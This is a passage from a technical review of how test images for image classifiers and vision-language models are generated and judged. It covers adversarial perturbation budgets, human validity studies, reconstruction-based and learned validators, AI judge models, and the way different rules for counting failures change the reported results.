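The budget in this experiment was larger than usual, at a straight-line distance of 30 between images of 224 by 224 pixels. Two unrelated photographs of that size are typically about 130 apart, and a limit of 8/255 per pixel value allows a distance of at most about 12. Participants had to choose one of nine animals and could not say that they saw none of them, so the 90% includes images that had become unclear as well as images that had turned into another animal. The short viewing time seems to matter less, since the effect was much the same for times between 100 and 800 milliseconds.

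Informal evidence suggests that changes within the smaller budget can alter the label people choose. In *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles*, Fort (2025) reports showing a lecture audience two images, changed by at most 8/255, that had fooled a robust classifier. Choosing from a short list of classes, most of the audience agreed with the classifier that a house was a road and that a sea was a mountain. But Fort used only two images and, having helped design the classifier, had a reason to want its errors excused.

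Fort's note also describes a mistake that is easy to make when an attack runs in rounds. Other researchers had attacked the classifier in up to 20 rounds, each limited to a change of 8/255, but each round started from the previous round's output, so the total change could reach 160/255. Testers can catch this by comparing the finished image with the seed.

People often notice changes that don't affect the label. A photograph can look grainy, for example, and still plainly show a horse. In an experiment in *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025), people could tell more than 80% of the time that an image had been altered at 8/255, the usual limit on how much each pixel may change.

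Bartoldson and colleagues propose leaving images that people identify as invalid out of the benchmark. But a fixed list of 727 exclusions would not be right for every model, because the attack computes new changes for each one. A test image that became unreadable when one model was attacked may stay clear when another is. Someone would have to check the new failures and a sample of the successes each time a model is tested.

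### Robust models still disagree with people

Robust networks only partly agree with people about how to label images. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, used a generative model to make 1,008 pictures on which two robust ImageNet classifiers disagreed. Sixty people then chose between the two classifiers' labels. Each of the four classifiers studied agreed with people's choices between 48.6% and 51.3% of the time, no better than chance.

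The average over the four classifiers had to be about 50%, because exactly one of the two classifiers agreed with whichever label a person chose. The result therefore shows only that no classifier did clearly better than the others. A more informative comparison uses 17 other robust classifiers that played no part in making the pictures. They agreed with individual participants 67.3% of the time on average, while participants agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. The pictures were deliberately difficult and had no seed images, so the gap is weak evidence about ordinary photographs. It does show that a high robustness score is not evidence that a model classifies images as people do.

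*A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (2026) studies large image changes that leave the model's answer the same. According to the paper, it is an open question whether robustness to small changes also helps against these large ones.

### Robustness scores since the audit

The score of 73.71% was a record in 2024. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, compared 186 robust models from the public leaderboard RobustBench, and the best one for CIFAR-10 at 8/255 scored 75.28%, a gain of 1.57 percentage points. Removing the disputed images raised the older model's score by 5.78 points, so the choice of which images to count affected the score more than the improvement in the models did.

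Bunzel uses RobustBench's reported robustness scores without correcting for invalid images. The best model therefore fails on 24.72% of the test set when judged by the original labels, but the score doesn't indicate how many of those images still show the labelled object.

*Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality* (2025) instead drops the numerical limit from the definition and counts a change as adversarial only if it leaves the true label the same. Under this definition, the 3 that became a 5 could not count against a classifier that answered "5". But to apply it, the tester has to know the true label of the changed image, which the numerical limit was supposed to make unnecessary.

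## Whether generated test images keep their label

A pixel budget at least keeps a test image close to its seed. Many test generators, which search for images a classifier gets wrong, have no such limit and may redraw the whole image. They still record a failure whenever the classifier's output differs from the seed's label.

### Three ways to make a test image

Riccio and Tonella compared five generators that between them use three methods.

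DLFuzz and DeepXplore alter the pixels of an existing image. DLFuzz adds faint noise, chosen to make a mistake more likely. DeepXplore brightens or darkens the whole picture, or covers part of it with a patch of random pixels. Neither tool limits the total change, so small changes can add up to a large one. DeepXplore turned some images almost completely white or black, so they could no longer be labeled.

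Sinvad and Feature Perturbations use a generative model. Sinvad adds a random amount to one number in the latent vector, the list of numbers from which the model generates an image. Feature Perturbations changes intermediate values that the model computes in its first layers. Either change can alter a digit's shape as well as its shading. A 5 can become unclear and then turn into a clear 6. The search can also reach combinations of numbers that never occurred in training, for which the model may generate meaningless images.

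DeepJanus edits a description of the object, in this case the curves of a handwritten digit. The result still looks like pen strokes, but moving one point on a curve can close the lower loop of a 5 and make it a 6. The method also needs a good description of the object, and Riccio and Tonella found none for complex photographs, so they tested DeepJanus only on digits.

### Validity, realism and label preservation

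A valid image need not keep its label. Suppose the seed is a photograph of a dog and the classifier names animals:

| Generated image | Valid | Realistic | Keeps the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same dog in evening light | yes | yes | yes |
| The dog with bright purple fur | yes | no | yes |
| A convincing photograph of a cat | yes | yes | no |
| A convincing photograph of a car | no | yes | no |
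| A jumble of fur, grass and paws | no | no | no |

An image that keeps its label is always valid, since people can confidently give it a label from the list. An image that had another label but now shows a cat causes the most trouble, because it passes any check of validity or realism, yet the test counts the correct answer, "cat", as a failure.

A classifier that misclassifies a purple dog has made a real mistake, but perhaps one that would never come up in use. *HyperNet-Adaptation for Diffusion-Based Test Case Generation* scores realism separately, because people may recognise an object in a cartoon-like image that is still a poor test.

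### What people saw in the images

Riccio and Tonella ran the five generators on MNIST digits, house numbers and ImageNet photographs. The seed class was the digit 5 for the first two datasets and pizza for ImageNet. Each tool produced 100 misclassified images for each digit dataset and 20 for ImageNet. On Amazon Mechanical Turk, 220 people labelled the images, two people per image. For the digit datasets, they could choose any digit or say that the image did not show one. For ImageNet, they chose between pizza, the classifier's answer, some other real object and no real object.

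In the table, "valid" is the percentage of images that people could label, and "kept" is the percentage of valid images that still had their original label.

| Tool | MNIST: valid | MNIST: kept | House numbers: valid | House numbers: kept | ImageNet: valid | ImageNet: kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepXplore | 81 | 92 | 77 | 79 | 90 | 94 |
| DLFuzz | 100 | 99 | 96 | 50 | 100 | 95 |
| Sinvad | 100 | 58 | 90 | 9 | 60 | 83 |
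| Feature Perturbations | 99 | 54 | 81 | 46 | 100 | 100 |
| DeepJanus | 100 | 93 | 61 | 9 | – | – |

The house-number images that Sinvad generated are the clearest case of valid images with the wrong label. The two judges agreed on whether 74 of the 100 images were valid. Of these, 67 showed a readable digit, but only about 6 still showed a 5. So the classifier had actually misread a 5 in only about 8% of the 74 apparent failures. The figure was about 5% for DeepJanus and only about 60% even for DeepXplore, the best tool on this dataset.

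Some of the other images may also have exposed mistakes by the classifier. If people read an image as a 1 and the classifier labeled it a 7, the classifier was wrong, though not in the way the tool recorded. The percentages compare people's labels with the original label, not with the classifier's output, so they do not show how often this happened.

Riccio and Tonella discarded the images on which the judges disagreed about validity. That removed about a quarter of the house-number images for most tools, and half of Sinvad's ImageNet images. This hardly matters for Sinvad's house numbers, because even if all 26 discarded images had clearly shown a 5, only 32 of the 100 failures would have been real. It matters more on ImageNet, where Sinvad's 83% comes from only six valid images. The differences between tools on ImageNet are too small to mean much.

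DLFuzz changes images only slightly, so its 50% on house numbers is surprising. These photographs are small and often blurry, and some include parts of neighbouring digits, so people may not have read some of the seeds as a 5 either. The judges labelled only the generated images, so the study cannot distinguish labels the tool destroyed from labels that were already unclear.

One seed class per dataset is also a narrow basis for general conclusions. Some classes resemble others more closely than the rest do. A few strokes can turn a 5 into a 3 or a 6, while few things look like a pizza, so other seeds could give quite different figures.

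### Why a search for failures finds lost labels

These percentages cover only the images that the classifier got "wrong", not all the images that a generator produced. If a generator turns a 5 into a 6, a good classifier changes its answer and the tool records a failure. If the image is still a 5, the same classifier usually gets it right and the tool keeps searching. Images that lost their original label therefore make up a larger share of the recorded failures than of all generated images.

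This effect should grow as classifiers improve, because a better classifier makes fewer real mistakes but correctly classifies more of the images whose true label has changed. In earlier work, Riccio and Tonella similarly found that failure-causing images were more likely to be invalid when the tool generated them for a high-quality system than for a low-quality one.

### Validators based on reconstruction

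Riccio and Tonella also tried two automatic validators. Both use an autoencoder trained on the same images as the classifier. The autoencoder should redraw unfamiliar images badly, so the validator rejects an image that differs too much from its redrawn version.

The two validators set the cut-off differently. DAIV, which Dola and colleagues developed, needs a set of images from outside the classifier's task, such as clothes for a digit classifier, and uses the cut-off that best separates them from ordinary images. SelfOracle needs only ordinary images. It fits a statistical distribution to the errors on the training images, and the tester chooses what share of ordinary images it may wrongly reject. Riccio and Tonella set this share at 0.01%.

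On average, the validators agreed with people on 78% of the images. Because most of the images were valid, a validator that accepted every image would have scored about 88%, averaged the same way.

The counts of invalid images are more revealing. People judged 95 images invalid, of which DAIV rejected 40 and SelfOracle 29. But 30 of DAIV's 40 and all of SelfOracle's 29 were house numbers made by DeepJanus. These are black-and-white outlines that look nothing like the training photographs, and the validators rejected almost every one, including 46 that people could read. Of the 65 invalid images from the other tools, DAIV rejected 10 and SelfOracle none. (SelfOracle would have caught more with a less lenient cut-off, at the price of rejecting more good images.)

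Both kinds of error occur because reconstruction measures how familiar an image's details are, not what the image means. MNIST digits have a pure black background, so a little noise there makes an image unfamiliar. DAIV rejected 59 of 99 DLFuzz digits that people could read easily. ImageNet photographs, by contrast, contain so many textures and edges that an autoencoder trained on them can reconstruct almost anything. Both validators accepted every ImageNet picture, including four of Sinvad's that people found meaningless.

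Even a perfect validator of this kind would not detect that an image no longer matches its label, because a clean 6 resembles the training data as much as a clean 5 does. Both validators accepted all 100 of the house-number images that Sinvad generated.

### Staying close to typical images

A generator can also avoid producing unusual images. Riccio and Tonella suspect that Sinvad did badly partly because, unlike Feature Perturbations, it lets the generative model's internal values go beyond the range seen in training.

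Merabishvili, Weißl and Stocco (2026), in *Latent Regularization in Generative Test Input Generation*, studied a stronger restriction called truncation. It replaces the latent vector w with

w′ = w̄ + ψ(w − w̄)

where w̄ is the average latent vector and ψ is a number above 0 and up to 1. At ψ = 1 nothing changes. At ψ = 0.6 the vector moves 40% of the way to the average, which makes the image more typical of what the model draws. The generator then blends the image with one from a rival class until the classifier's output changes.

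Two annotators looked at 25 such images for each setting. They saw the name of the original class and decided whether each image was a valid example of it. The paper calls accepted images "human-validated", but the annotators were judging whether an image kept its original label, so a readable 6 made from a 5 would fail.

| ψ | MNIST | Fashion MNIST (clothes) | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (no truncation) | 44% | 92% | 52% |
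| 0.9 | 48% | 96% | 52% |
| 0.8 | 64% | 100% | 64% |
| 0.7 | 56% | 100% | 60% |
| 0.6 | 80% | 96% | 68% |
| 0.5 | 68% | 100% | 64% |

On MNIST, truncation raised the number of accepted images from 11 to 20 out of 25, a larger difference than chance would usually produce. A truncation value of 0.6 beat 0.5 by only three images, which is too few to establish it as the best value. On CIFAR-10, truncation added four accepted images. Acceptance of the clothing images was already high without truncation, so it could not rise much.

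Truncation also makes the tests less varied. On a standard measure of perceived difference, the average difference between accepted digits fell from 0.194 without truncation to 0.152 at ψ = 0.6. A tester who truncates heavily may get cleaner labels but miss failures that only unusual images would reveal.

Other tools measure how much an image has changed instead of limiting the change. *Latent Anchor-Driven Test Generation for Deep Neural Networks* (2026) uses a separate vision model to compute numerical descriptions of the seed and the test image, then measures the distance between them. Like pixel distance, this distance does not establish whether the label has changed.

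### Starting from a chosen class

A tester can also do without a seed photograph and ask a generative model for a picture of a particular class. Some models take the class as an extra input, and others take a written prompt such as "a photo of a pizza". If G(z, c) is the image that the model draws from random numbers z and class c, the tester assumes that

*O*(G(z, c)) = c

where *O* gives the true label, as before. The tool then changes z until the classifier stops answering c, so the assumption has to hold for every z along the way as well as for the first.

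*Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation* (Maryam, Biagiola and colleagues, 2024) compared this approach with starting from a real image. The autoencoder started from dataset images, the GAN (a generator trained to fool a second network that tries to spot fakes) from a class label, and the diffusion model from a prompt. The same search procedure controlled all three, and 364 people labelled the results, with two people labelling each image. The table gives the share of apparent failures that people judged to be valid images with the intended label, using the larger of two search steps. Images on which the judges disagreed about validity count as false failures.

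| Task | Autoencoder | GAN | Diffusion model |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 36% of 99 | 44% of 96 | 14% of 87 |
| House numbers | 12% of 66 | 18% of 83 | 4% of 95 |
| CIFAR-10 | 10% of 39 | 7% of 69 | 43% of 87 |
| ImageNet teddy bear | 64% of 14 | 27% of 85 | 53% of 87 |
| ImageNet pizza | 60% of 25 | 44% of 99 | 86% of 73 |

Naming the class in the prompt did not reliably keep it in the image. The diffusion model did well on pizza, but only 4 of its 95 apparent failures on house numbers were real. Maryam and colleagues had also lowered the setting that controls how closely the model follows the prompt, from 3.5 for the first image to 1.4 during the search, which may have made it easier for the class to disappear.

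The check on the first image is weak too. The tool keeps the image only if the classifier under test gives the expected label. It therefore discards a real failure when the classifier misclassifies a genuine 5, and starts the search from a wrong label when the classifier labels something else as a 5. Merabishvili and colleagues show a digit that the classifier accepted but annotators had rejected as an example of its class. The classifier's answer changed only after truncation had turned the digit into an acceptable example.

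Newer diffusion methods seem to keep the class more often. *HyperNet-Adaptation for Diffusion-Based Test Case Generation* describes a method that generates an image of a given class, then trains a small added network until the classifier gives a chosen wrong answer. It penalises pixel differences from the first image, so the picture should change no more than necessary. People judged that the original class was still present in 79% of cases, compared with 46% for the diffusion tool from Maryam and colleagues and 29% for Mimicry, the generator used in the truncation study. The new method also scored highest for realism, at 0.75 out of 1, against 0.44 and 0.39 for the other two.

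These figures come from only 20 images each for the new method and Mimicry, and four for the other tool. The 20 participants agreed only moderately, scoring 0.34 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The question also named the class, which probably made people more likely to see it.

### Changing the scene around the object

Sivakumar, Ferraro and Gokhale (2026), in *Stress-Testing Visual Recognition and Reasoning in the Goldilocks Zone*, keep the class name in the prompt and change the rest. For example, a language model turns "a photo of a dragonfly" into a dragonfly perched on a porcelain teacup. An image generator draws the scene, and an object detector rejects the picture if it finds no dragonfly. The method then keeps the picture a classifier does worst on and adds another change, for up to three rounds.

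To test the detector, seven people looked at 699 images generated without using it. They agreed with the detector on 521. It passed 79 images in which they didn't see the object it was checking for, and rejected 99 in which they did. The paper reports 84%, calling it recall in one place and precision in another. The counts fit precision much better, which would mean that about 16% of the images the detector passed lacked the object. The share could be higher in the finished tests, because a classifier looking for a dragonfly will fail on a picture without one.

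Even when the object is in the picture, its label may no longer be the only correct one. Adding a hot-air balloon was the change that most often made a picture the hardest for all six classifiers used in the search. If a classifier answers "balloon" for a dragonfly next to a balloon, the test counts the answer as wrong even though the picture contains a balloon.

Some tests do not need the image to keep its label. *SeFaR* (Mozumder, Pasareanu and colleagues, 2026) tests a driving system against the written requirement that the car must not accelerate if a vehicle is in front, in the same lane and within 10 metres. The tool can turn the vehicle ahead from a car into a truck without changing the correct response. The edit must still leave the vehicle in the same lane and at the same distance, and Mozumder and colleagues say they assume it does. Another of their tests adds a dust storm to a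 Mars photograph and requires the system to detect large rocks. The assumption is harder to accept there, because thick enough dust would hide the rocks.

### Generating without a search for failures

Dünkel, Jesslen and colleagues (2025), in *CNS-Bench*, measured how images stop matching their labels as a generator makes a change stronger, without searching for images that fool a classifier. They had a diffusion model draw 100 ImageNet classes, then added snow or a cartoon style in five steps. They started with 4,000 images at each strength and kept 2,966, dropping those whose version without snow or cartoon style failed automatic checks.

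| Strength of the change | Images that still showed their class | Share of 2,966 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2,955 | 99.6% |
| 1.0 | 2,906 | 98% |
| 1.5 | 2,740 | 92% |
| 2.0 | 2,498 | 84% |
| 2.5 | 2,110 | 71% |

Dünkel and colleagues accepted most of these images automatically, because existing classifiers recognised them and they matched a description of the class. Fourteen graduate students, who also knew which class to look for, labelled the remaining 2,700 or so. Two students labelled each image, and it was excluded if either answered "not class".

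A standard classifier scored much lower on the unfiltered images than on those that passed the labelling, so some of its apparent errors came from pictures that no longer showed the intended class. Filtering too strictly causes the opposite error. A filter that only compared images with a text description removed 90% of the bad images but also 36% of the good ones. Many of those good images were hard to classify, so removing them made the classifier look more robust than it was.

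Dünkel and colleagues added comparisons with the unchanged image, which cut the loss of good images to 12% while removing 88% of the bad ones. They applied this filter to a larger set of 420,000 generated images covering 14 kinds of change, and it kept 192,168. When people checked 300 of the kept images, they found three that did not show the labelled class.

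## Who judges what a changed image shows

The reported share of changed images that keep their label depends on who judged the images and what question they answered. Researchers have used crowdworkers, graduate students, members of their own team and, increasingly, other AI models. Their procedures differ enough that two studies of the same images could report quite different numbers.

### What to ask human judges

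Suppose a tester blurs a handwritten 5 and shows it to ten people, who can choose any digit or "not a digit". Five choose 5, two choose 6 and three choose "not a digit". If the tester removes the last option, those three people have to guess. If they all guess 5, then 5 gets 80% of the answers, which is enough for the 70% rule that Tramèr and colleagues used. With the option, 5 gets only 50%, so the image has no judged label under that rule.

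Forcing people to choose a label therefore tends to hide which images they can't read. A forced choice suited Gaziv and colleagues, who wanted to know whether people's choices moved from one animal to another, but a tester who needs to know when to expect ⊥ has to let people decline to give a label.

Viewing time also affects what people can recognize. Hu and colleagues showed each picture for 0.2 seconds, and *LAION-C* allowed 2.5 seconds. A short viewing time is sensible for testing road-sign recognition, because a driver may have little time to read a sign, but it can make a readable image count as unreadable. If the tester wants to know whether the object is still visible, people should be able to look for as long as they like.

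Judges are also more likely to see an object if the question names it, as the questions did in the truncation study by Merabishvili and colleagues and in *CNS-Bench*. Sivakumar and colleagues named the true label and the classifier's answer, and offered "both" and "neither" as further options. This format can reveal that a picture contains two objects, but it may also lead people to see an object they would not have named themselves.

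Showing judges the seed image helps them see what changed, but it may also lead them to see the original object in a picture that no longer shows it clearly.

### When judges disagree

Bartoldson and colleagues let one confident person keep an image in the test set, while Brown and colleagues wanted every judge to agree. Riccio and Tonella discarded images on which their two judges disagreed about validity. The counts in their paper make it possible to work out what other rules would have given:

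| Images | Both say valid | Both say invalid | Disagree | Valid if the tester discards disagreements | Valid if they count as invalid | Valid if they count as valid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DLFuzz, house numbers | 70 | 3 | 27 | 96% | 70% | 97% |
| Feature Perturbations, house numbers | 61 | 14 | 25 | 81% | 61% | 86% |
| DeepJanus, house numbers | 46 | 30 | 24 | 61% | 46% | 70% |
| Sinvad, ImageNet | 6 | 4 | 10 | 60% | 30% | 80% |

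Discarding disagreements also makes people seem more certain than they are. If a share p of all possible viewers would call an image valid, two random viewers agree about it with probability p² + (1 − p)². When they do agree, the probability that their shared verdict is "valid" is

p² / (p² + (1 − p)²)

For an image that 70% of viewers would call valid, this comes to 84%, and the tester discards the image 42% of the time. The tester is most likely to discard images that divide viewers, but often should accept more than one output for these images.

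### Using a model as the judge

A large search produces too many images for people to check. Duan, Lin and Yang (2026) use an AI model as the judge in *VLTEST*. Their tool, VLTest, tests vision-language models on three tasks: deciding whether a caption matches a picture, deciding whether a statement about two pictures is true, and answering questions about a picture. It can change the picture, the text or both.

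To change a picture, VLTest encodes it as a 32-by-32 grid, with each cell containing one of 8,192 "visual words". It replaces the picture's 15 most common words with others and decodes the grid back into an image. Encoding and decoding can themselves alter a colour, a count or some lettering, so the tool uses a decoded copy of the original picture as the seed. It drops the seed if the correct answer has changed, which happened for 2% to 6% of seeds.

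Let s₀ be the seed with its text, s the changed input, A(s) the set of correct answers for s, and M(s) the tested model's answer. The metamorphic relation is conditional:

if A(s) = A(s₀), then M(s) must be in A(s₀)

A tester who keeps the original label applies the second half to every changed input. VLTest applies it only if the correct answers have stayed the same, and otherwise requires nothing.

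The dataset supplies reference answers for the seed. For questions about pictures, these are the answers that at least four of ten people gave, so they form an acceptable set with a threshold of 0.4. If the tested model's output for a changed input is not a reference answer, the input becomes a candidate. It becomes a confirmed failure only after the judge, a model called Llama-4-Maverick, has made two checks in separate calls:

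1. The judge receives the seed, the reference answers and the changed input, but not the tested model's output. It decides whether the expected answer is preserved or changed, or whether the input is invalid. It can also abstain.
2. The judge receives the same material together with the output, and decides whether the output is correct for the changed input.

VLTest confirms a failure only if the expected answer still holds for the changed image and the output is incorrect. The judge doesn't see the output during the first check, so a plausible wrong answer can't influence what the judge treats as correct. The second check catches correct answers missing from the reference list, such as synonyms.

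In one example, VLTest altered the shading of some donuts and reworded the question "What color are the donuts?" The tested model answered "brown" for the original image and question and for each change alone, but "yellow" when both changes were made. The donuts were still brown, so this was a confirmed failure.

### What the checks found

The main experiment covered six models, each trained for one of the three tasks, and produced 148,314 candidates:

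| Outcome | Candidates | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed failure | 121,235 | 81.7% |
| Expected answer had changed | 21,961 | 14.8% |
| Input was invalid or the judge abstained | 3,065 | 2.1% |
| Output was correct but not a reference answer | 2,053 | 1.4% |

A tester who counted every candidate would report 22% more failures than the judge confirmed. Many of the extra failures would be clear false alarms. Two of the tasks have only two possible answers, so when the correct answer changes, a model that abandons the old one must have given the new one. This applies to 14,217 of the 21,961 candidates whose correct answer changed, assuming the judge was right about them.

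When VLTest changed only the picture, the judge confirmed between 86.3% and 91.6% of candidates, depending on the model and task. Automatic filters raised these figures by removing many unsuitable images and texts before the test. In a separate comparison on three of the models, the overall confirmation rate was 81.6% with the filters and 71.8% without them.

If a test combines changes, their combined effect needs checking as well as each change separately. In 8.3% of the 110,152 candidates with both a changed picture and changed text, the combination altered the correct answer although neither change did so alone.

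Duan and colleagues compared the judge's verdicts with labels from nine graduate students who had not helped write the paper. Two students labelled each sampled input independently, and a third settled disagreements. If no two of the three agreed, the reported failure counted as wrong. The students decided on the correct answer before they saw the tested model's output, and they did not know the judge's verdict or which method had made the input. Agreement between the first two students was 0.82 for the expected answer and 0.88 for the output, on a scale where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

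The students agreed with between 88.8% and 94.6% of the failures that VLTest's main version reported, depending on the task and the type of failure. The lowest agreement rate among the other methods compared was 80.0%. The samples were small, so these percentages are imprecise. For example, one rate of 92.3% has a 95% confidence interval from 79.1% to 98.4%.

The students also examined 200 candidates that the judge had rejected, and agreed with 85% to 95% of the rejections, depending on the reason. The judge therefore wrongly accepts some candidates and wrongly rejects others. It sometimes overlooked a change in the correct answer, perhaps because the reference answers biased it towards "preserved", a risk that Duan and colleagues acknowledge. It also contradicted itself in 2.8% of the candidates that combined two changes. It found that the reference answers were still correct after at least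 one of the changes on its own, then marked the model wrong for giving one of those answers.

These checks cover only inputs that became candidates. If an edit turns brown donuts yellow and the model still answers "brown", its output matches the reference answer and VLTest reports no error. The conditional relation cannot detect this kind of mistake, which Tramèr and colleagues described as an invariance-based error.

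### Object detectors and image-quality scores

Simpler automatic judges are easier to run but less informative. The object detector that Sivakumar and colleagues used agreed with people on 521 of 699 images (75%). It wrongly rejected 99 images and wrongly passed 79. Each of the seven participants judged a separate batch of about 100 images, so the study did not measure how often two people would agree about the same image.

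The 75% is weaker evidence for the detector than it looks, because a rule that accepted every image might agree with people just as often. If n is the number of images in which the person and the detector agreed that the object was missing, that rule would agree with people on (521 − n) + 99 = 620 − n images. The detector does better only if n is more than 99, and the three totals do not determine n.

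The paper's figure of 84% matches the share of images containing the object that the detector passed (521/620) only if n is 0, which would mean that every image the detector rejected contained the object. This seems unlikely, so the 84% is probably a miscalculation. The share of passed images that lacked the object is 79/(600 − n), which is at least 13%.

*TestifAI* uses an image-quality score, Kernel Inception Distance (KID), as a rough guide to validity. KID measures how much a set of altered images differs from the unaltered ones. A tester can exclude combinations of changes whose score is above a chosen threshold.

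The KID score sometimes works better than adding up the strengths of the changes. In one example, the strengths added up to 10 for two altered versions of the same image, but the version with a KID of 0.044 was probably still valid and the one with a KID of 0.088 probably was not. In another dataset, however, some images were recognisable while others with the same score were not, and some images with higher scores were easier to identify than others with lower scores.

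*TestifAI*'s tool computes a single score for each combination of changes, using the whole set of images, so a dark photograph that becomes unreadable gets the same score as a bright one that stays clear. The threshold on this score can therefore remove a whole combination of changes, but it cannot pick out the individual images that people can no longer recognise.

### Training a judge on people's answers

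In *DEEPNAQQAL*, Maryam, Biagiola and colleagues (2026) trained a network to predict whether people would call an image valid. They started with VGG16, a classifier trained on ImageNet, and replaced its final layer with one that outputs "valid" or "invalid". For digits and house numbers, they used the images and human labels from Riccio and Tonella. For ImageNet, they used the same generators to make a larger set of 480 images and collected new labels. They trained the network on 70% of the images and tested it on the rest.

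The table shows how often each validator agreed with people. DeepSVDD measures how far an image lies from typical training images. The last row is calculated from the counts in the earlier study.

| Validator | MNIST | House numbers | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepNaqqal | 98.0% | 85.9% | 96.1% |
| DeepSVDD | 82.6% | 79.2% | 68.4% |
| SelfOracle | 83.4% | 75.9% | 93.9% |
| DAIV | 67.7% | 70.1% | 94.7% |
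| GPT-5.1 | 78.2% | 75.2% | 92.2% |
| GPT-4o | 77.7% | 68.2% | 89.6% |
| Accept every image | about 96% | about 81% | – |

On both digit datasets, only DeepNaqqal did better than accepting every image. Its advantage almost vanished when Maryam and colleagues trained it on four generators and tested it on the fifth. It then averaged 96.0% on MNIST and 81.9% on house numbers, compared with 95.9% and 80.9% for accepting everything.

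These averages combine results that differ by generator. On house numbers from DeepJanus, many of which are invalid, DeepNaqqal scored 73.7% without having been trained on that generator's images, while accepting every image would have scored about 61%. On those from DLFuzz, which are nearly all valid, it scored 84.9%, below the score of about 96% for accepting every image. A validator of this kind is therefore most useful for a generator that often produces invalid images.

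DeepNaqqal also has two limits that its accuracy does not reflect. Like the older validators, it does not check whether the original label still applies to the changed image. Its training and test sets contained no images on which the two human judges disagreed, so its scores are weak evidence of how well it handles difficult cases.

GPT-5.1's result suggests that the choice of question matters for a model too. The prompt defined validity and asked for a yes-or-no verdict. In one comparison on MNIST digits from DLFuzz, people judged every digit valid, but GPT-5.1 agreed on only 26.3% of them. It may have read the digits correctly but treated the faint noise as a sign that the image was invalid. Asking which digit the image shows would test this, and would also give the tester a label to compare with the original. GPT-5.1 dates from 2025, so newer models may do better.

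*Test Input Validation for Vision based DL Systems An Active Learning Approach* (2025) describes a way to reduce human work without removing people from the process. In active learning, the system selects the images people should label next, usually the ones likely to improve it most. According to Maryam and colleagues, their validator checks whether a changed image is an acceptable modification of its original. This is closer to checking whether the original label still applies than to checking whether the image can be labelled at all.

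Other research suggests that testers should compare several judge models with people before choosing one. *Order Is Not Layout* (2026) tested four models on 2,400 expert-labelled results from image generators. Their agreement with the experts ranged from 0.47 to 0.81, on a scale similar to the one used for the students' agreement.

A poor judge can also change which system seems best. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) examines a fault called a mirage, in which a model answers as if it had seen a picture it was not shown. People found this fault in 24.6% of a set of responses, while two judge models found it in 39.0% and 49.0%. People rated the original model the worst of three versions, but both judges rated at least one modified version worse. These judges assessed written answers rather than altered images, but a biased judge could distort a comparison of image classifiers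 in the same way.

### When the judge and the tested model make the same mistake

A judge model may have the same weaknesses as the model it is judging, because both may have learned from similar data. Suppose an edit adds fog to a photograph of a dog, people can still recognise the dog, and the tested model answers "wolf". If the judge also classifies the dog as a wolf, it wrongly treats the expected answer as changed and rejects a real failure. If the edit instead turns the dog into a wolf and neither model detects the change, the tested model still answers "dog" and passes.

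Both mistakes hide failures, so checking only the reported failures cannot reveal them. The judge's overall accuracy doesn't show how many failures are hidden either. Suppose a test uses 1,000 changed images, and the tested model is wrong about 200 of them and the judge about 80. If their errors are unrelated, both should be wrong about roughly 16 images. If the judge is wrong only about images that the tested model also gets wrong, both are wrong about 80. The judge is 92% accurate in both cases, but its errors could hide 8% of the tested model's failures in the first case and 40% in the second.

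As a precaution, Duan and colleagues chose a judge from a different model family than any model they tested. They also chose an image filter that did not share its vision component with any tested model, and rejected an alternative because two of the tested families were built on it.

Using different model families reduces the risk but does not remove it. In the study by Sivakumar and colleagues, three other models were 11.9 percentage points less accurate on the hot-air balloon pictures that were hardest for all six classifiers than on other versions of the same pictures. Some of those models may simply have named the balloon, but the result still shows that quite different models can give something other than the expected label on the same pictures.

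Students who reviewed a sample of the rejected candidates disagreed with 5% to 15% of the rejections, so the judge had probably discarded some real failures. But Duan and colleagues did not measure whether the judge was more likely to be wrong when the tested model was wrong, or ask people to check a sample of the inputs that passed.

A tester could measure this by having people label a random sample of all the changed images, including those that passed. The tester could then compare the judge's error rate on images the tested model got wrong with its error rate on the rest. In the example of 1,000 images, a rate of 8% in both groups would give no sign of shared errors. If the judge were wrong about 50 of the 200 images the tested model got wrong, but only 30 of the other 800, the rates would be 25% and about 4%. The tester would then have good reason to replace the judge or have people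 check more of its verdicts.

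## What a failing test means under each choice

Once people have judged what each perturbed image shows, a tester can apply every rule to the same outputs and compare the results. The run below is invented. A classifier labelled 1,000 seed images correctly, a tester changed each one, and the classifier then gave these outputs:

| What the changed image shows | Images | Original label | Another label | ⊥ |
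|---|---|---|---|---|
| Still its original class | 800 | 680 | 90 | 30 |
| Clearly a new class | 60 | 35 | 20 | 5 |
| Either of two classes | 60 | 30 | 25 | 5 |
| Nothing recognisable | 80 | 40 | 25 | 15 |
| Total | 1,000 | 785 | 160 | 55 |

For the images that clearly show a new class, all 20 of the other labels are that class. Each ambiguous image could show its original class or one other, and all 25 of the other labels are that second class.

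### One run under five rules

The number of failures depends heavily on the rule:

| Rule | Original class | New class | Either of two | Nothing recognisable | All failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original label required | 120 | 25 | 30 | 40 | 215 |
| Original label or ⊥ | 90 | 20 | 25 | 25 | 160 |
| ⊥ always required | 770 | 55 | 55 | 65 | 945 |
| Original label, or either label if ambiguous | 120 | 25 | 5 | 40 | 190 |
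| Judged by what the image shows | 120 | 40 | 5 | 65 | 230 |

Under the original-label rule, the 160 labels that differ from the original and the 55 error signals (⊥) all fail. According to *Towards Assessing Deep Learning Test Input Generators* (2025), tools that generate test images often rely on this rule. If ⊥ is also allowed, only the 160 differing labels fail. If ⊥ is required for every image, every label fails, including the 680 correct ones.

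The last rule expects the original label for the first 800 images, the new label for the next 60, either label for an ambiguous image and ⊥ for an unrecognisable one. With this rule as the reference, the others make the following errors:

| Rule | Failures | False alarms | Missed failures | Wrong verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original label required | 215 | 60 | 75 | 135 |
| Original label or ⊥ | 160 | 45 | 115 | 160 |
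| ⊥ always required | 945 | 755 | 40 | 795 |
| Original label, or either label if ambiguous | 190 | 35 | 75 | 110 |

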